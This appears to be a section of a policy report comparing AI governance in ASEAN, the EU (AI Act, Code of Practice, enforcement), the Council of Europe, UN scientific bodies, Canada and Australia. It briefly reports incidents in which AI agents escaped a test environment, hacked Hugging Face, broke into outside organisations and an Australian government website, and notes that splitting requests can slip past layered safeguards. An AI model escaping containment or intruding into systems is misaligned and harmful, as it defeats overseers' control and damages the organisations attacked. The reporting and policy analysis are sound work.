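ASEAN's chair changes every year, and so do its priorities. Malaysia promoted the safety network in 2025. In 2026 the Philippines concentrated on helping small firms use AI, and THEPHILBIZNEWS expected the leaders to adopt a declaration on the subject. Singapore took over for 2027 with the theme "deeper integration, wider partnerships", according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reported that Singapore's plans for AI include shared tools and easier movement of data across borders. The AI summits similarly lost their focus on safety as their hosts changed, but ASEAN at least has a permanent working group that can continue unfinished work.

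Members also look for help outside the region. ASEAN and Japan issued a joint statement on safe AI in January 2026. In November, Malaysia called for more cooperation with China on AI governance and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Phar and Li argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not protect Southeast Asia from harm caused by frontier AI. They are probably right that neither power would make warning the Philippines or Indonesia its first priority, but ASEAN has yet to give its own network the means to warn them.

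Singapore now wants more than voluntary cooperation. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In a framework convention, states first accept general obligations and negotiate the details later. Two days earlier, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had said that countries with different rules could agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

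As chair, Singapore could first try sharing reports of serious AI failures within ASEAN. The members already have a regional computer emergency response team that they use to share information about cyberattacks and coordinate their response. They could ask it to accept reports of AI failures too, and the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur could analyse them. Members could take part without having an AI law. If an agent leaked customer data in the Philippines, a bank in Thailand might then hear about it within days.

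## Europe: a regional law, an industry code and a treaty

ASEAN can only advise on AI, but the European Union can pass laws that bind its 27 members and any company that sells to their 450 million people. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of frontier models for breaking it. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, has written an AI treaty that countries outside Europe can also join.

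### Which models count as a systemic risk

Most of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". These are models so capable that their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU.

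*Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which three testing institutes examined together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

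The threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. These exceptions matter because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

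The threshold is probably too low now. The experts who drafted the safety rules for these models assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider what models can do. Otherwise, its staff may spend their time on models well behind the frontier.

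### From four duties to a code

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the law, lists four extra duties for the developer of a systemic-risk model. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. The law does not specify which tests are good enough or how long a developer may take to report an incident.

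A code of practice fills in these details. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. They worked in four groups and published successive drafts for comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final text of July 2025 has ten. The drafters could have merged some commitments, so the drop alone does not show that they weakened the Code. In March 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner in charge, objected that the draft confused the criteria for classifying a model with the harms its developer must assess.

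The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out four steps that a developer must complete before it releases a model:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and mass manipulation.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
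3. Compare the results with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and go through the steps again.

The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. A company might, for example, define one tier as the ability to take over a small firm's network without human help. It would need the safety margin because its testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities. The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

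The Code also requires companies to use outside evaluators, who should get at least 20 working days for most tests. A company is exempt if its new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

A developer must report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm, such as to someone's health or property. These deadlines are much more exact than any promise made at the AI summits.

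### How a company's promise becomes evidence

Companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but nobody had the job of checking them. A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office its full framework, as well as a report on each model by the time the model is released. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the summary scores.

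The law allows developers to rely on the Code to show that they have met their four duties, until a formal European standard replaces it. Whether a company follows its own framework therefore becomes evidence of whether it has met those duties. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

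The Code keeps two weaknesses of the earlier frameworks. Companies still define their own risk tiers, although they must now justify them to a regulator. They must publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce a risk, so outsiders may see less than the AI Office does.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral had missed the deadline for its Seoul commitment, which was less firm than the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

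A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law. Meta must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, which may take more work and invite more questions. xAI must do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions. If these fail, it can demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92* (European Commission) allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the source code. Britain's institute has no such legal power to obtain models.

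*Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk from its model, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a company with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but much less well once people have downloaded the weights.

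The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then the office had a difficult case, because during the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations.

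On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned model recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

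Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the tests in which these incidents happened, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before release. But the Act also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code's signatories agreed to manage risks both before and after release. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case that the Act applies, at least to a model already on the market. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, European law does not cover the period when a company runs its most capable systems with the fewest safeguards.

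*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Three advocacy groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare.

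That would take more experts than the AI Office has. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). The Code's drafters had called for 100. They pointed out that Britain's institute, which has no rules to enforce, had recruited better by paying more and hiring faster. The Commission has since gained some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). But its members are advisers with other jobs and cannot replace permanent staff who know how to test a frontier model.

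### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Days before enforcement of the AI Act began, the EU amended it through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment mostly gives developers and users of "high-risk" systems more time to comply, such as those that help make decisions about people's jobs, education or credit. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

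| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
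| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards for high-risk systems might not be ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. That is a fair reason, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan must wait 16 months longer for protection.

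The amendment softened rules that affect thousands of ordinary businesses but left unchanged the duties for frontier models, which affect a few very large developers. It also gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe has 46 members, including Britain, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine, and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven states outside the organisation, including Canada, Japan, Australia and the United States, helped negotiate it.

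Ten parties signed the convention on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. A signature only expresses an intention to join, and the convention binds a state once it ratifies. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The African Union's cybersecurity treaty needed fifteen ratifications, yet even with its lower threshold the convention was still not in force at the end of 2025.

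Governments that join the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights and democratic processes, that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and that someone assesses risks before and during use. These obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies that work for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. A state could therefore join and regulate its police closely while relying mostly on guidance for its frontier developers.

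The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law. It also does not cover most research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. Much of what matters most about frontier AI therefore falls outside the treaty, including military use and many of the experiments that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

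There is a good argument for the exemptions. Without them, the United States and several other countries would probably not have signed, and a narrow treaty can still protect someone whose government uses AI to decide on benefits or asylum. The convention's members will meet regularly and report on what they have done, which puts some pressure on those that do little. But it has no fines or inspectors, so it adds little to the EU's control over developers. It offers more to countries such as Canada and Japan, which had a say in its text but not in the AI Act's.

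### Do European rules spread?

The Council of the EU, where member governments vote on laws, suggests that the AI Act could set a global standard, as the EU's data protection law did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that sells in a large, strict market may follow that market's rules everywhere if that costs less than making separate versions of its product. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

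European requirements for testing should work quite well outside Europe, because a developer trains a frontier model once and sells much the same model all over the world. If it tests the model for biological risks to satisfy the EU, users in Brazil and Kenya benefit too. Requirements about release work less well outside Europe, because a company can easily switch a service off in one region.

Some evidence suggests that companies and evaluators have adopted the Code's structure. In August 2025, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offered developers a free template based mainly on the Code, and METR later combined it with the requirements of California's SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) used the Code to assess eight American and Chinese companies, including some that never signed it. Neither document proves that a developer changed its behaviour.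 But a template that satisfies two laws makes it easier to follow both, so companies have less reason to resist the stricter one.

Lawmakers elsewhere have also borrowed from Europe. Vietnam's AI law, which is risk-based like the EU's, already applies to new systems, while the EU has postponed its own duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. California's SB 53 is weaker evidence of European influence, because companies had safety frameworks before Europe required them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

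The main evidence against the Brussels effect is that companies sometimes delay or withhold models in Europe, as the Centre for the Governance of AI found they did with 11% of model releases. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. These powers are much less useful if the company keeps the model out, because Europe then gets neither the product nor a clear right to examine it. This happened at first with Claude Mythos, though Anthropic later voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

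The US government has more direct influence over these companies than the EU does. The Code lets a developer redact parts of its reports if national security laws require it, so an American secrecy order could deprive the AI Office of the test results it most needs. The US government could also stop a company from offering a model to Europeans. EU leaders have so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI, though they hope the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will help, according to Uuk.

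European rules are therefore more likely to affect how companies test and document their models than who gets to use them. The effect will also depend on enforcement, so a government thinking of copying the AI Act will want to know whether the AI Office can get useful answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and what it does if it can't.

### What a small country gains from a bloc

If Malta, with fewer than 600,000 people, alone demanded a frontier model's test results, the developer could stop selling there. A developer that refused the same demand from the Commission would risk losing a market of 450 million people and being fined a share of its worldwide sales. EU membership gives small states this bargaining power even if they have no frontier developer or testing institute.

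EU countries also share experts. National authorities can ask the scientific panel for help with their own enforcement, according to a Commission regulation on EUR-Lex. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, as *AI scientific panel* (European Commission) explains, so the largest members cannot take all the seats. Countries don't each need a team that can examine a frontier model, though they can still build their own expertise, as France has done with its evaluation institute.

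Small states can also influence how the law works in practice. Every member state has a seat on the AI Board, which coordinates enforcement among governments. In November 2026 its chair was an official from Ireland, which has about five million people, fewer than Singapore.

In return, a small member gives up much of its freedom to act alone. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so a government that finds it too slow cannot start its own case against a developer under the same rules. Larger countries can also outvote it. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, while in ASEAN even the smallest member has a veto. For frontier AI, the exchange is probably worthwhile, because a small share of the vote on a binding law gives a small country much more influence over a developer than a veto over advice.

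## The United Nations and the shared scientific reports

Even small EU countries are covered by a law that can require developers to answer questions. Most of the other 166 members of the United Nations have no such law, and few of them employ people who could examine a frontier model. They rely on information from others, often the company that sells the model. Two groups of scientists, one that began at the Bletchley summit and one that belongs to the UN, now write reports to give governments a common set of facts.

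### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to have scientists assess what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it, according to the Canadian think tank IISD, and staff at the AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

The team had an interim version ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. It also issued two shorter updates between the full editions, the second on risk management.

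More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which reviewed the draft. China nominated a member but the United States did not, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. Bengio and colleagues explain that the nominees gave "technical feedback only". The writers used this feedback, and comments from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where they thought it appropriate, so no government or company could veto a sentence.

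This also lets the writers leave disagreements open. On jobs, they report that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others expect lower employment and wages. On progress up to 2030, they present four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it. This makes the report easier to write, but it also means a government can disown it more easily.

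The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The team dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on risks from the most capable models, partly because the UN's new panel would cover the wider risks.

### Several imperfect safeguards

The 2026 edition's main finding on risk management is that every known safeguard can fail and that several together work better than one. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and watch for suspicious accounts. If each of these three safeguards independently stopped 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. In practice they are not independent, because a user who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps may get past all of them.

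Developers have also had to make decisions without clear evidence. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, so they released them with extra safeguards. These are a reasonable precaution for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but much less so for one with published weights.

Since some safeguards will fail, Bengio and colleagues also discuss how societies can absorb the damage, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Countries without a frontier developer can do this work themselves.

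Some of the report's ideas have reached legislation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where participants said that Chinese AI law includes the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects. They also discussed California's SB 53, whose incident-reporting rules draw partly on the report. These remarks are anonymous and second-hand, but they suggest that lawmakers use the report even in countries that nominated nobody to its advisory panel.

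### The UN appoints its own scientists

A group advising the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended a scientific panel on AI, and UN members promised one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

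The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against. The 117 countries that voted in favour included China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

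The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa, whereas only three African countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The overlap saves time, but it means governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

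The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

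The panel acknowledges gaps in the evidence. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect, and the panel draws no general conclusion about jobs. It also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as codes of ethics and technical standards, but little evidence of how well they work, so governments have few proven policies to copy.

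A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. The criticism has some merit. The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but it gives each member's country and not their employer. Readers need to know both, because companies employ so many of the field's leading scientists.

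### The climate panel as a measure

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists have assessed research for governments since 1988. Both panels' reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. IPCC authors can estimate how much warming would follow from a given level of emissions, but cannot tell a government to tax petrol. The AI panel can report that outsiders rarely get to test frontier models, but cannot call for a law that would let them.

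Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations either. Both still come close to doing so. IISD's summary has the Safety Report "recommend" several layers of safeguards, and the UN panel calls a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

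Unlike the Safety Report, the UN panel may not assess autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI, because its founding resolution limits it to civilian matters.

The larger difference from the IPCC is that no government approves either AI report. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This can weaken the wording, but it makes it hard for a government to claim later that it never accepted the findings.

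During the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel's work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They largely prevailed, which probably helped the panel publish within four months of its first meeting.

The IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of reports, which leaves time for extensive review. AI scientists cannot wait that long. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become about three to eight times longer between two annual reports and, even at the slower rate, more than a thousand times longer over six years.

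Annual reports also go out of date. The February edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. To keep up, the UN panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects, and it plans a first full report in 2027. But the panel has yet to consult outside experts widely, as the Safety Report did before publication. For now, governments should treat the panel's preliminary report as a good survey of existing research and not as a settled scientific verdict.

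### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from business, research and civil society attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

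The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. According to IT-Online, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar hoped it would become AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

Participants disagreed about what should come first. In the 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first. The European Union wanted a credible scientific basis for policy and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

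The meeting produced a summary by the two chairs instead of a negotiated declaration, so no government has to stand by it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
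- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

None of these is about testing frontier models or deciding when one is too dangerous to release, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap with priorities in sequence, and the chairs' four points are much vaguer than that.

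Supporters of the Dialogue never expected two days of talks to produce a treaty. Several participants at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe considered Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence global AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also see it as a rare opportunity when other forms of cooperation are shrinking. Bringing 163 countries together was an achievement, even if they agreed on little.

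### Why developing countries start with access

Many developing countries argue that access to AI is a question of governance as well as money, because a country that can neither build nor examine AI systems has little say in the rules for them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI largely supports this view, describing the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops.

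A country that rents a foreign model accepts the developer's choices about safeguards and languages. It can also lose the service overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

Poor performance in local languages is also a safety problem. In Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer in California is unlikely to notice such an error, and a health ministry may not catch it in time if it has no one who can test the system.

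Developing countries therefore want finance as well as principles. At Geneva, the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, called on governments to back their commitments with money and measurable progress. Earlier, at the General Assembly, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China and asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair role in shaping AI governance.

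The argument has limits. Computers and cheap access will not enable most countries to train a frontier model or influence how others train theirs. Models with published weights give a country more independence, because nobody can revoke them, but they are also easier to misuse. A government may also prefer to talk about capacity because it does not want limits on its own use of AI, for instance in surveillance.

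The two priorities conflict less when the money pays for people who can test AI. Kenyan officials, for example, wrote fraud tasks for the international Network's third joint test. The UN panel points out that a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss it. Training more local testers would increase these countries' influence and make the models safer.

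### The American objection

The US government rejects any governing role for the UN over AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", WTOP (2026) reported. Eight days after the panel's term began, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that people will not benefit from AI if bureaucracies and centralised control hold back its adoption.

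Many UN members have no experience with frontier AI, and some would use international rules to justify censorship at home. A universal body that had to approve new models could also delay useful ones for years.

But the panel only publishes research summaries, which the US government can ignore. It cannot approve or forbid anything, and two of its members are American. A better objection would be that the panel duplicates the Safety Report, though the United States did not nominate anyone to advise on that either. By staying out, the US government gives up influence over texts that other countries will read. Axios (2025) also warned that if an AI disaster happened, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

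### A framework within a year

The American objection applies much better to Guterres's next proposal. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged governments to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

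The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to hold AI companies to account, as governments do with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. He did not explain who would oversee the companies or what would happen to one that refused oversight.

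The response in Bridgetown was friendly but had a different emphasis. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. The summit's closing text called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

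The United States had rejected this kind of plan long before Guterres proposed it, and a framework without US participation would not cover most frontier developers. Participants at the July meeting did not expect the General Assembly to achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One of them thought the UN could do more by coordinating existing bodies than by creating new frameworks. The Nordic countries proposed a new institution in the autumn anyway, and China has already founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

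A year is also very short for the UN. Members took 11 months to agree on the terms of the scientific panel they had promised in the Global Digital Compact, and the panel's first report came 22 months after that promise. The smaller group at Bletchley had an interim report after six months and a full one after 14. If UN members needed almost a year to set up a panel that can only give advice, they are unlikely to agree on independent oversight of the world's most valuable companies in the same time.

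A small group that includes the right countries is likely to make more progress on testing rules than a body open to every country. Universal membership matters more for gathering evidence, because AI can fail anywhere and in any language, and governments are more likely to trust findings that their own scientists helped to write. The UN can collect this evidence without American consent, though it would still need American companies' help to learn what happens inside their laboratories.

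Guterres will not be able to pursue the plan himself, as his term ends on 31 December 2026. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants at the July meeting said it is the last one under the Dialogue's present mandate. Unless members extend that mandate, the Dialogue will end six months before Guterres's deadline.

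## Canada and Australia: two middle-sized countries compared

Canada and Australia are rich democracies with more resources and international connections than most UN members. Both belong to the G20 and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and helped found the Network of testing institutes. Together they have about 70 million people, roughly as many as Britain. But both rely mostly on American companies for frontier models.

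Canada has tried to lead other middle powers, and its prime minister wants a new international body for AI. Australia moved more slowly and had no AI safety institute until 2026. In June of that year, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. This gave the government a practical reason to ask what obligations developers have to the countries their systems affect.

| | Canada | Australia |
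|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Launched in November 2024 | Announced in November 2025, set up in 2026 |
| Host | Industry ministry, with the National Research Council | Industry ministry |
| Budget | C$50 million for expansion, announced in June 2026 | No figure given at the announcement |
| Research base | Three national AI institutes, the developer Cohere and the non-profit LawZero | The science agency CSIRO and university researchers |
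| Domestic law | No general AI law; bills on privacy and online safety | No general AI law; relies on existing laws |
| Alliances | Five Eyes, G20, G7 | Five Eyes, G20 |
| Main initiatives | A "technology stability board"; a technology alliance with Germany | A review of the OpenAI incident; agreements with other institutes and with developers |

### Two young institutes

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is part of the industry ministry and draws on the National Research Council, the government's research body. It funds outside experts through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and runs projects that the government chooses, such as joint tests with other countries.

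In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute. That is about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion in spending, a total reported by Swensrude (2026) in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. The institute's executive director also runs a policy department as a senior assistant deputy minister. The institute published its first blog post, on what testers should disclose, in July 2026, 20 months after it was set up.

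Australia announced an AI safety institute two years after signing the Bletchley Declaration. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, said on 25 November 2025 that it would test and monitor AI models and advise the government on gaps in its laws. When an interviewer asked about the institute's cost and staffing, Ayres said only that the funding would appear in the usual budget documents. Campaigners had wanted an institute since 2023. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Australians for AI Safety called it a "great start" but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and focus.

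Six months later, Australia's AI Safety Institute was still "currently being established", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes an agreement with Britain. The institute now has technical specialists and works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It also sponsors a national forum on AI safety and advises regulators.

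The institute's website also lists Australia's part in the Network's joint tests, but Australian researchers did that work before the government had announced the institute. Australia could therefore contribute to shared testing with borrowed scientists, but it lacked a permanent team that followed frontier models and could quickly tell a minister what a new one meant for the country.

Both institutes can be criticized as too small to test frontier models alone. Both have far less testing experience than Britain's institute, and neither institute's description of itself includes a staff number. They also have a problem of access that a bigger staff would not solve, because they would still have to ask companies for access to restricted models. According to a Senate of Canada transcript, after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a senator asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether he had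 talked to the company about letting Canadian agencies use it.

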